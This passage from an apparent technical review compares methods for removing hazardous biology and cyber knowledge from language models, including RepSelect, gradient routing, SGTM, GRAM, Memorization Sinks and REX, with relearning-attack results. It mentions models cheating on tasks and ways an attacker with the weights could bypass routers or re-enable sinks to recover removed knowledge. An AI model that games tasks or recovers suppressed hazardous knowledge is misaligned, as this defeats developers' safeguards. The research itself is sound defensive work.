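Their account of why this happens is less convincing. They describe the weak directions as specific to the forget set, but their own measurements show that the strong directions are more specific to it. The ten strongest directions contain 19.3% of the variation in hazardous text and 4.5% of the variation in harmless biology text, a ratio of 4.3. For the weak directions, roughly the 300th to the 400th, the ratio is only 1.4. Even so, each strong direction holds about 0.45% of the variation in harmless text, compared with about 0.04% for each weak one, so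 changing a strong direction does more damage to harmless knowledge.

RepSelect works as follows:

1. Train a small add-on set of weights, called an adapter, on the forget set for one pass. This makes the model show the unwanted behavior clearly, so that the later steps target the right signals.
2. With the adapter on, run the forget set through the model once. For each MLP weight matrix, add up the gradients that would make the forget set less likely, but do not apply them yet.
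3. Split each summed gradient into directions and find the 512 strongest. Each has an input side and an output side, as in the curvature edit that Merullo and colleagues used.
4. Damp these directions on both sides, the strongest ones most.
5. Discard the adapter and change the model's weights in one step, using the damped gradient.

If λᵢ is the strength of direction i and λ_min is that of the weakest of the 512, the damping divides by λᵢ/λ_min once for each side, which leaves

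new strength = λ_min² / λᵢ

For example, suppose three directions have strengths of 100, 10 and 1. The first division makes all three strengths 1, and the second leaves them at 0.01, 0.1 and 1. After this damping, the direction that would have dominated the edit contributes least.

To compare methods fairly, Sondej and colleagues set the same limit on side effects for all of them. They stopped training once a model's predictions on Wikipedia text had moved more than 0.01 from the original's in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Under this limit, RepSelect kept MMLU scores within one or two percent of the original model's.

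The relearning test followed Deeb and Roger's design. Unlearning covered 189 biology questions, with three short paraphrases of each answer. Fine-tuning then made ten passes over the 282 paraphrases for 94 of the questions, and the model was scored on the other 95. The table gives the average probability per token of the correct answer in Llama-3.1-8B. Each value is the highest reached during that kind of fine-tuning, as if the person doing the relearning had stopped at the best moment.

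| Probability of the correct answer (%) | No unlearning | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| After fine-tuning on related hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| After fine-tuning on harmless biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| After fine-tuning on unrelated text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |

After the hardest of these tests, the probability was still 13 points lower with RepSelect than without unlearning, and 2 points lower with NPO, the best of the older methods here. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times that of the best alternative. Fine-tuning designed to counter RepSelect recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning.

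The comparison is better evidence about side effects than about durability. The budget stopped NPO early, when it had lowered the probability by only 2.3 points, so fine-tuning had little to restore. The evidence that RepSelect's effect lasts comes from its own column, where the rise from 2.0% to 3.8% is small.

It is harder to tell whether the facts are gone. A model that had never learned them would still give the correct answer some probability, because it would have learned what answers to biology questions usually look like. Sondej and colleagues compare RepSelect with the original model and with other methods, but not with a model like this. If such a model scored 6%, a score of 3.8% would point to some remaining suppression as well as lost knowledge.

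### Minor components

Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), applies the same idea at an earlier stage. RepSelect calculates an unlearning step and then damps it, whereas MCU removes the dominant directions from the model's internal signals before calculating the unlearning loss. The loss then mostly rewards changes along minor directions.

MCU can be added to other methods, and the results depend heavily on the method. One is MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP layers to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones on the forget set. Another is Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang (2025) describe in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. CIR, a forerunner of RepSelect, removes common directions from the signals and gradients before each unlearning step. The table shows accuracy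 on filtered WMDP questions after unlearning and then after a relearning test like Deeb and Roger's.

| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy (%) | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU after biology unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 → 48.7 | 28.8 → 53.9 | 46.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1 → 57.5 | 26.0 → 52.0 | 60.3 |
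| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 64.5 |

MCU alone makes little difference in either subject. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, which halves the biology score after relearning and also preserves the model's general ability. Adding MCU to CIR lowers the score further, to within two points of chance in biology. In cybersecurity, relearning raised the score by 5.7 points with MCU and by 17.0 without it, partly because the version without MCU started at 20.2%, well below chance. The final scores, 31.6% with MCU and 37.2% without it, are a fairer comparison.

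Xiao and colleagues also checked that the choice of directions matters. When they removed the same number of middling or random directions instead of the dominant ones, the final cybersecurity score was about 37%, the same as with CIR alone. Guessing would score about 25% on this multiple-choice test. The result is good evidence for the second explanation, but it is not fully independent of RepSelect, because the best results build on a method by two of the RepSelect researchers.

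### Does this make a new architecture unnecessary?

These methods weaken the first premise of the case for separation, that unlearning strong enough to destroy facts must also damage general ability. In an ordinary model, RepSelect and the combination of CIR and MCU made biology knowledge much harder to recover while lowering MMLU scores by at most a point or two. One RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes on a single chip. A developer with an existing model would need a strong reason to retrain it with a new design instead.

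The results also suggest that ordinary networks already have some of the separation that defenders want. In their follow-up tests, Sondej and colleagues found a better version of RepSelect, which takes its directions from the retain set. It approximates the edit

change in weights ∝ G⁻¹ · (forget-set gradient) · A⁻¹

where A and G summarize the inputs and output gradients of a weight matrix on harmless text. These are the same two matrices that Merullo and colleagues used to estimate curvature. Their edit deletes everything in the flat directions. RepSelect also favors flat directions, but the forget-set gradient determines how it changes them, which provides the aim that the curvature edit lacks.

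But this separation is a matter of degree, and the separated directions run through the same weights. A developer therefore cannot delete one block of parameters and be sure that the knowledge is gone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that models are not organized in a way that suits removing abilities after training. RepSelect and MCU show that this view is too pessimistic for lists of specific facts, at least when the fine-tuning is modest.

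However, the researchers tested both methods on the same facts they had unlearned, including those held out from fine-tuning. A developer has no ready list of hazardous facts, and would have to write down every one in advance or hope that unlearning some also removes the rest. The filtered questions also exclude skills. If a skill such as rescuing failed experiments relies on directions that much harmless biology also uses, an edit that avoids those directions will tend not to remove the skill.

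The tests are also small. RepSelect withstood ten passes over 282 short texts, while O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 305 million tokens. By Xiao and colleagues' formula, a change that survives the smaller amount of training might not survive the larger, and training on that much text could teach the facts directly anyway. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that no standard benchmark uses an opponent who has the weights, knows which unlearning method the developer used and adapts to it. Sondej and colleagues did try two such strategies against RepSelect, but they designed it, and outsiders are more likely to find a defense's weak points.

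## Training a model so that hazardous knowledge sits in removable parts

With the methods described so far, developers start from a trained model and have to find the weights that hold its hazardous knowledge. They can instead choose those weights before training. Boglioni and colleagues did this with invented personal details, but only to test unlearning methods. Other researchers have used the approach to remove knowledge, by deleting the weights chosen to hold it.

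### Letting labels decide what each weight learns

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to restrict this, which most later methods build on. In its simplest form, the change that example i makes to weight j is

change = −η · mᵢⱼ · gᵢⱼ

where g is the gradient, η is the step size and m is a mask that depends on the example's label. A mask of 1 lets the weight learn from the example, and a mask of 0 stops it. The mask affects only learning. When the model makes a prediction, all its weights take part as usual.

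In a small experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. Digits 0 to 4 could shape only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. They then trained a separate decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Training without routing does not produce this split. A network trained that way on only one group of digits could still encode the other group well enough to redraw it.

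For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a procedure with three steps, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen words in the forget set, slow down or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

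Researchers tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The forget set contained every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When all these stories were labelled, gradient routing had modest success. After relearning on 64 of them, a model trained on filtered data had recovered the least. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU after adjusting for the general damage it had caused.

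In a larger test that came closer to hazardous knowledge, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was general. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with 20 steps on two passages. Afterward, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on virology. This suggests that some of the removal was specific to virology, though relearning from two passages is a very mild test.

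### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the several thousand MLP neurons in every transformer block for the forget set. Training then follows three rules.

| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that learn |
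|---|---|---|
| Labeled as forget set | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labeled as retain set | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The rule for the retain set prepares the rest of the network for this by training it to work without those weights.

SGTM also applies its masks only after calculating all the gradients normally, discarding those for weights that should not change. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients as they traveled back through the network, which also changed what earlier layers learned and still let some forget data affect weights outside the removable part.

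Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They left 1% of the Spanish text unlabeled, to imitate a classifier that misses some documents. After they deleted the removable part, the model was almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. A model trained on filtered data, with the same 1% left in, had learned more Spanish. However, the finished SGTM model was only about as good at English as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through its training.

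Spanish is fairly easy to separate because most of its words do not occur in English text, but biology is harder. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's own classifier to find the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computing a standard model would need to reach the same performance.

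| Computing penalty (%) | Biology | Neighboring fields | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |

The penalties for general knowledge are negative with filtering because the training time it saved went to more general text. SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the neighboring fields. It also removed slightly more biology than the weak filter, but did far more damage to those fields. Removing a subject evidently still affects related subjects, even when training has confined it to chosen weights.

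The relearning test fine-tuned all the weights on a mixture of biology and other articles until the model predicted biology as well as a standard model. After RMU, this took 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. After SGTM, it took 350 steps and 92 million tokens, seven times as many. The strictly filtered model also took 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one took 325. By this measure, removing biology with SGTM was about as durable as leaving the articles out of training.

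The SGTM model might have been slow to relearn biology only because SGTM had made it worse in general. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when they were no better at general knowledge than the SGTM model, and repeated the test. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained with the weak filter. However, its biology loss fell faster at the beginning, and the researchers suspect that the deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

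Another result makes it less clear that SGTM had built a working store of biology. The model's computing penalty on biology was 85% before deletion, so it had never learned the subject well. Looser masks and more reserved neurons reduced this penalty to 30%, but they also made deletion less effective, lowering the penalty afterward from 99% to 88%. A poor store would be a problem for a developer who also wants a full version for vetted scientists, though it may not matter to one who only wants to remove biology.

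### A core and its modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted to be able to offer both kinds of version from one training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each transformer block a large core MLP and a small extra MLP for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in), over the extra modules i

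where E₁ is the core, which always runs, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The layer looks like a mixture of experts, but it has no router. During training, the label on the text determines which module runs, and afterward the developer decides.

Two probabilities control how strictly training separates the core from the modules:

- **Auxiliary spread (p_as).** On text about a sensitive subject, the core and the matching module make the prediction together, and the module always learns from it. The core and the other shared weights learn from it only with probability p_as.
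- **Core robustness (p_cr).** On ordinary text, the core always learns. With probability p_cr, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns.

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios, because a given difference in loss can mean very different things for different subjects. For each subject, they fit a curve L(s) to the loss of a standard model after s training steps. They then use the curve in reverse to find how many steps a given loss is worth:

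compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the standard model)

For example, suppose the standard model's loss on virology falls in proportion to s^(−0.1), where s is the number of training steps, and ends at 2.0 after 10,000 steps. With the virology module deleted, a GRAM model has a loss of 2.2, only 10% higher. The standard model reached that loss after 10,000 × (2.0/2.2)¹⁰ steps, or about 3,900, which is 39% of its training, so the compute ratio is 0.39.

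Ideally, the ratio would be 1 for everything the developer keeps and 0 for everything they remove. But even a model trained without any virology papers scores well above 0, because it learns grammar and general science from ordinary text. The realistic target for a removed subject is therefore the ratio of a filtered model.

The clearest figures come from a small model trained on children's stories, with modules for four of the 48 topics. The figures also cover two other methods. The adapter method trains a core on ordinary text only, freezes it, and then trains a small set of extra weights for each topic. MaxEnt is applied after training and makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

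| Compute ratio | Ordinary topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column. The adapters removed more hazardous knowledge but also reduced performance on ordinary topics more. Relearning almost completely reversed MaxEnt's removal.

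When Roland and colleagues raised p_as from 0 to 1 in the same setting, the ratio for kept topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio for removed topics after relearning also rose from 0.78 to 0.97. Sensitive text improves the core, so the developer has to decide how much of that improvement to give up.

This choice affects the strongest argument for separate stores, which was that fine-tuning cannot recover an answer if the remaining weights and the fine-tuning data carry no information about it. GRAM does not meet that condition with the settings its designers prefer. In their tests on real data, p_as was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the sensitive batches. GRAM can still make recovery harder, but researchers have to measure by how much. The adapter method comes closer to meeting the condition, since its core never trains on text labeled sensitive.

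### Four domains and five billion weights

The main test on real data used a model with 800 million weights and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other code, plus about 40 million tokens for each removable subject. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core.

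GRAM and the adapters came close to matching filtering, on both the subjects they kept and those they removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while each of the other methods used only as much compute as one run. The GRAM model reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology with its virology module on. Relearning again reversed most of what MaxEnt had removed.

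The simpler adapter method seems as good as GRAM when every document has a correct label. But GRAM did better when several subjects were enabled at once. Its performance on virology stayed the same with all four modules running, while the adapters interfered with one another. This matters for a company that serves many kinds of customer, but much less for one that wants to delete everything hazardous before releasing the weights.

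In their relearning test, Roland and colleagues trained on only 512 passages from each removed subject, about 0.5 million tokens, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result from each run. SGTM's relearning test and the one by O'Brien and colleagues used far more text. Roland and colleagues describe their budget as that of a limited adversary, and expect that more data or computing would bring back part of the knowledge even in a filtered model.

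They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM and the adapters gave results close to filtering at every size. With all three methods, larger models had lower compute ratios on the removed subjects, both before and after relearning. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while large models learn more that is specific to a subject and so lose more when it is removed.

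The test itself may explain part of this trend. The training data grew about a hundredfold between the smallest and largest models, but the relearning sample stayed at 512 passages per subject, so it shrank relative to the standard model's training data. The two largest sizes also had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches, after which they should have shown the model less virology text. The anomaly shows that the method is sensitive to such settings, though it doesn't bear directly on removal.

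### When some hazardous text has no label

The strongest argument for GRAM over the simpler methods is that it works better with incomplete labels, and labels are never complete. Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 400 million weights by discarding the labels on half of the training data. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat the unlabeled half as ordinary text, while GRAM trained the core and all the modules together on it. After deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. GRAM did slightly worse on ordinary text, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering with partial labels.

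This is surprising, because nothing stopped the unlabeled hazardous text from changing the core. Cloud and colleagues had seen a similar effect in their forest stories, where gradient routing beat filtering whenever some stories lacked labels. Their explanation, which they call absorption, has three steps:

1. Labeled hazardous text creates useful features in the removable part, such as neurons that respond to viruses.
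2. These features also respond to unlabeled text on the subject and help to predict it.
3. The model therefore makes smaller errors on that text, so the other weights have less reason to learn the same features.

The training loss illustrates the third step. The push to raise the score of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the removable part has raised p to 0.9, the push on all the weights is only a tenth as strong as when p is near zero.

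A test of DEMix, an older design that assigns each domain its own expert, suggests that the parts have to work together for the removable part to absorb knowledge from unlabeled text. In DEMix, only one expert per layer handles a given text. When Cloud and colleagues applied it to the forest stories with some labels missing, the unlabeled ones went to the expert for ordinary stories. That expert learned about forests without any help from the forest expert, so deleting the forest expert did not remove that knowledge.

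Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly. They gave their bilingual model text in each language with all the masks off, and measured how much training on that text would change each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish text would mostly change the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. English text would change the remaining weights only slightly more than Spanish text would, a difference that seems too small to explain how little Spanish those weights learned. The researchers think the direction of the changes probably matters too.

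The researchers also measured how much Spanish leaked into the weights that were kept. When a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, the model retained about as much Spanish after deletion as a standard model would learn from 965,000 tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabeled text had leaked. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

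These tests may be easier than real use, because the missing labels were a random sample. A classifier for hazardous text is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as a paper on another subject that includes a dangerous method. Features learned from the labeled documents might not respond to the kinds the classifier misses. Absorption can extend somewhat beyond the labels, though. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state, that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

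The same example shows that if a module absorbs related material, removing the module may also remove harmless knowledge. Roland and colleagues say they have not yet directly tested whether absorption explains GRAM's advantage.

### Why localization is not enough

Even if all the hazardous knowledge is in the removable part, deleting that part can harm the model's other abilities. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) warn of this in *Memorization Sinks*, where they used a form of gradient routing to train a small model on children's stories, 100 of which were repeated 128 times. The repeated stories could change only one group of MLP neurons, and the other stories could change only the rest. This model learned more slowly than a standard one. Deleting the neurons for the repeated stories also made it worse at new stories, and the damage grew as training went on.

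They call the cause co-adaptation. The mask controls which neurons learn, but all of them still contribute to every prediction. Suppose the right output for an ordinary story is 1, and a neuron reserved for repeated stories happens to contribute 0.3. The other neurons then learn to supply the remaining 0.7. Deleting the reserved neuron leaves an output of 0.7 instead of 1, even though that neuron never learned anything from ordinary stories.

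SGTM and GRAM both reduce this problem by leaving the removable parts out of some or most predictions on ordinary text. In the children's stories test, setting GRAM's other probability, p_cr, to 1 made some module run on every ordinary batch. The core's compute ratio with all the modules off then fell to 0.79, compared with about 0.93 at intermediate settings. Localization can therefore permit clean removal, but only if the rest of the model has been trained to work without the removable part.

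Ghosal and colleagues proposed a different solution, called Memorization Sinks. A group of shared neurons learns from all text. The remaining neurons are the sinks, and each passage always activates the same small selection of them. The shared neurons cannot rely on any one sink, because each is off most of the time. No mask keeps memorized passages out of the shared neurons, so the method relies on training to store them in the sinks without being forced to.

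Deleting the sinks removed only part of what the models had memorized. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, it closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models stayed about as good at new stories as standard models. This helps limit verbatim copying, but the removal of hazardous knowledge would need to be much closer to complete.

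### A set of sinks for every source

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended the idea from repeated passages to whole sources. Their models, called NULLs, have a shared backbone of neurons that runs on all text. Each source also has its own sparse mask, which turns on a fixed set of sinks. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a separate source. Each MLP layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and 100 of those sinks ran for each article. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title chose the 100 sinks.

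Each sink serves about 75,000 articles, and two articles share one or two sinks on average. Each article has its own combination of sinks, so a limited pool can serve millions of articles.

Facts specific to one article settle mostly in the sinks, even though nobody labels them for the model. The backbone learns a fact when it trains on the article, but training on every other article changes the same neurons and partly erases it. The sinks are active on far fewer articles, so they keep more of the fact. As a simplified example, suppose that a backbone weight b and a sink weight k have to add up to 1 for the model to know a fact. Each training pass on the article raises both equally until they do. Between passes, other articles erase half of b but only 1% of k. After many passes, k reaches about 0.98 and b only about 0.02 each time the model relearns the fact.

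| After reading | Backbone (b) | Sink (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Eventually | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Once the sink holds most of the fact, the model makes little error on it, so the backbone has almost nothing to relearn. But a fact that appears in many articles stays in the backbone, because the other articles keep reinforcing it there.

To test removal, Ghosal and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer to a fill-in-the-blank question with the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. They counted a ratio above 1 as knowing the fact. For comparison, they trained another model without the target articles. The facts fell into three groups:

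- **Unique facts** appeared in one article, and the model trained without that article did not know them. Turning off the article's sinks removed these facts from the NULLs model too.
- **Shared facts** appeared in several articles. They survived in both models.
- **Inferred facts** appeared in only one article, but the model trained without it could still predict them from related material. They also survived in both models.

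Gradient ascent and NPO, by contrast, damaged facts from similar articles about as fast as the facts they were meant to remove.

Inferred facts should survive untraining, as in a copyright claim over one document, but their survival is a problem when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge. To prevent it, the developer would have to treat the whole subject as a single source.

An experiment with the Harry Potter books came closer to this. The researchers sorted web pages into 5,000 clusters by topic, added the seven books as one more source, and trained another billion-weight model. With the books' sinks turned off, the model predicted text from the books about as well as a model trained only on the web pages. Prompts that an algorithm designed to draw out the books' text also worked about equally well on both models.

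They then fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured the loss on another part. Fine-tuning reversed NPO's unlearning within 10 steps, while the NULLs model relearned at almost the same rate as the model that had never seen the books. This is stronger evidence than slow recovery alone because it includes a comparison with a model that never saw the data, which Deeb and Roger found missing from most tests of relearning speed. But the books are an unusually distinct subject, full of invented names, whereas a hazardous branch of biology shares most of its vocabulary and methods with harmless branches.

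The experiments also turned the sinks off without deleting them, and used the sinks of the most similar source instead. A company that keeps its weights private can do the same. But anyone who downloaded the weights might be able to turn the original sinks back on, so a developer would have to set those neurons to zero before releasing the weights. Because other sources use some of the same neurons, the model would also lose a little of what it learned from them.

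### Separating subjects instead of reasoning

These methods separate one subject or source from the rest, but none produces the cognitive core that Karpathy describes, which would separate reasoning from facts. GRAM's core contains the general facts of its training text as well as its grammar and reasoning, and the backbone in NULLs keeps every fact that enough sources share.

A module can hold skills as well as facts, because it learns whatever helps to predict text on its subject. SGTM removed the ability to write Spanish, and one of GRAM's modules held much of the model's ability to program in Lisp. This may be an advantage for hazardous knowledge, because removing a hazardous subject's module could in principle also remove procedures that a store containing only facts would not hold.

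This approach could still work even though models need extra copies of facts for the later steps of reasoning. GRAM puts a module in every block, so those copies could also end up in removable parts. The researchers measured loss and simple recall, but did not test whether the model could still use a removed fact to answer two-hop questions.

Overlap between subjects is a more basic limit. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. If the developer keeps harmless text that teaches a skill, the core will learn that skill. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially. Routing can at best reduce the trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping useful knowledge.

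It is also uncertain whether these results hold for larger models, since the largest one tested has 5 billion weights and most of the detailed results come from models with under a billion. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so they relied on loss, as Roland and colleagues did. Loss usually predicts ability fairly well, but it can't show whether a model would be of practical help to someone planning an attack.

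Later training might also undo the separation. Developers follow pretraining with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and neither Roland and colleagues nor Ghosal and colleagues know how these would affect it. If a developer ran such training with the hazardous module on, the core might learn to reproduce part of what the module holds. Deleting the module first would avoid this, but the developer could then no longer offer vetted users a version that includes it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since used routing after pretraining, on models with up to 32 billion weights, but to confine a behavior, cheating on tasks, rather than knowledge.

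Finally, the developer has to decide before pretraining what might later need removing. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a removal request that does not match one of the sources they defined. If a subject turns out to be dangerous only after the model is finished, there is no module for it, and knowledge of it is spread through the core.

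## Moving hazardous knowledge out of a model already trained

To build a removable module into a finished model, a developer has to move knowledge the model already has into that module. Ward and colleagues did not have to do this, because the behavior they confined was new to their models. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a method that attempts such a move, called REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts).

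REX needs a mixture-of-experts model. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary unlearning often just trains such a model's router to send hazardous questions to other experts. The experts that held the knowledge keep it, and someone with the weights can bypass the router to reach it.

### How REX makes a removable part

The main example here is a version of Qwen3.5 with 256 experts in each of its 40 layers, eight of which run for each token. REX has six steps:

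1. Count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference. An expert that handles 10% of hazardous tokens and 2% of general ones ranks ahead of one that handles 30% of both, which does general work.
2. Weaken the eight originals by multiplying them by a fixed factor, 0.5 for Qwen3.5 on biology. At full strength, they would compete with their copies for hazardous text. At zero, the model would lose much of its general ability.
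3. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the copies, and general text only the original experts. The copies stay off for general text, so the original experts learn to manage without them. Both kinds of text train the routers, while all other weights, including the attention layers, stay frozen.
4. During this training, add two losses that steer hazardous text toward the copies and general text away from them.
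5. Delete the copies. This is the excision.
6. Apply a light round of RMU to the experts that remain in three early layers, to disrupt any hazardous text that the model can still process.

The first of the two routing losses depends on z, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the copies. Up to a constant factor, it is

max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text, and max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

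so it disappears once the copies get at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. The second loss applies only to general text:

max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

Here h is the highest score the router gives any copy, and s is the lowest score among the eight best original experts. If s is 1.50 and h is 1.45, the copy narrowly misses the top eight, but the gap of 0.05 is too small, so the loss is 0.05 and training pushes the copy's score down.

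After this training, the copies received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on hazardous biology text in the three models that Jin and colleagues tested. For cybersecurity, where the forget set was much smaller, the copies received 35% to 47%.

The method "relocates" knowledge by copying it and then trying to erase it from the originals, so its success depends on how thoroughly the originals lose it. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 on biology, the copies learned nothing during step 3 and kept what they had taken from the originals, apart from a little added noise. The originals had to lose that knowledge through the weakening in step 2 and through training on general text, which did not reinforce it.

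REX's main advantage over SGTM and GRAM is that it needs no new pretraining. Steps 3 and 4 took 273 million tokens for biology on Qwen3.5.

### How much the experts held

The table follows Qwen3.5 through the biology version of the procedure.

| Accuracy (%) | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| After training, copies attached | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| After excision | 62.9 | 78.6 |
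| After excision and RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |

The original model scored 58.2 points above chance. After excision, it still scored 37.9 points above chance, or 65% of the original margin, so most of the measurable knowledge remained in the weights that a developer would release. Jin and colleagues say this happened because the original experts lost only part of the knowledge and because some of it was in weights that the procedure never trains, such as the attention layers. RMU then lowered the score by another 30.5 points, more than excision had, but fine-tuning tends to reverse RMU's effect.

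The copies did hold something specific. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of original experts at random lowered it only to 78.9% on average.

Jin and colleagues report a larger effect. When they put the copies back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%, and they conclude that the copies store the knowledge. Part of this rise probably has another cause. Before the RMU step, the same copies made a difference of only 18.9 points, compared with 48.4 after it. RMU disrupts hazardous text as it passes through the remaining experts. With the copies back, much of that text takes a different path and may escape the disruption, so the rest of the model could answer from knowledge it never lost. If so, about 30 of the 48 points reflect how well RMU blocked the remaining knowledge rather than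 what the copies contain.

A test of the separate steps on Intern-S2 also suggests that it is hard to move knowledge into the copies. Deleting the copies lowered the model's score by 15.8 points with only the gradient masks (from 84.2% to 68.4%) and by 15.1 points with the full method (from 79.4% to 64.3%). The additional steps seem to have weakened biology throughout the model without putting more of it in the copies, although each version was run only once.

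The side effects fell mostly on neighboring subjects. Qwen3.5's accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU dropped from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on all other subjects dropped from 81.7% to 79.0%. Intern-S2's accuracy on the neighboring subjects was 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after the same RMU step without excision. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that excision removes knowledge, whereas RMU suppresses answers to the benchmark. They may be right, but the released model would also be noticeably less useful to medical students.

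### What survives fine-tuning

To measure durability, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on 250 million tokens of general instructions and answers. They then calculated how much of the removal was left:

kept share = (original score − score after fine-tuning) ÷ (original score − score before fine-tuning)

A value of 100% means that fine-tuning restored nothing, and 0% means that it restored everything. For Qwen3.5 on biology, three cases matter:

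- **RMU alone:** (83.2 − 78.3) ÷ (83.2 − 44.1) = 4.9 ÷ 39.1, or about 13%.
- **REX, fine-tuned with the copies attached:** (83.2 − 42.8) ÷ (83.2 − 32.4) = 40.4 ÷ 50.8, or about 80%.
- **REX, fine-tuned after excision:** (83.2 − 63.0) ÷ (83.2 − 32.4) = 20.2 ÷ 50.8, or about 40%.

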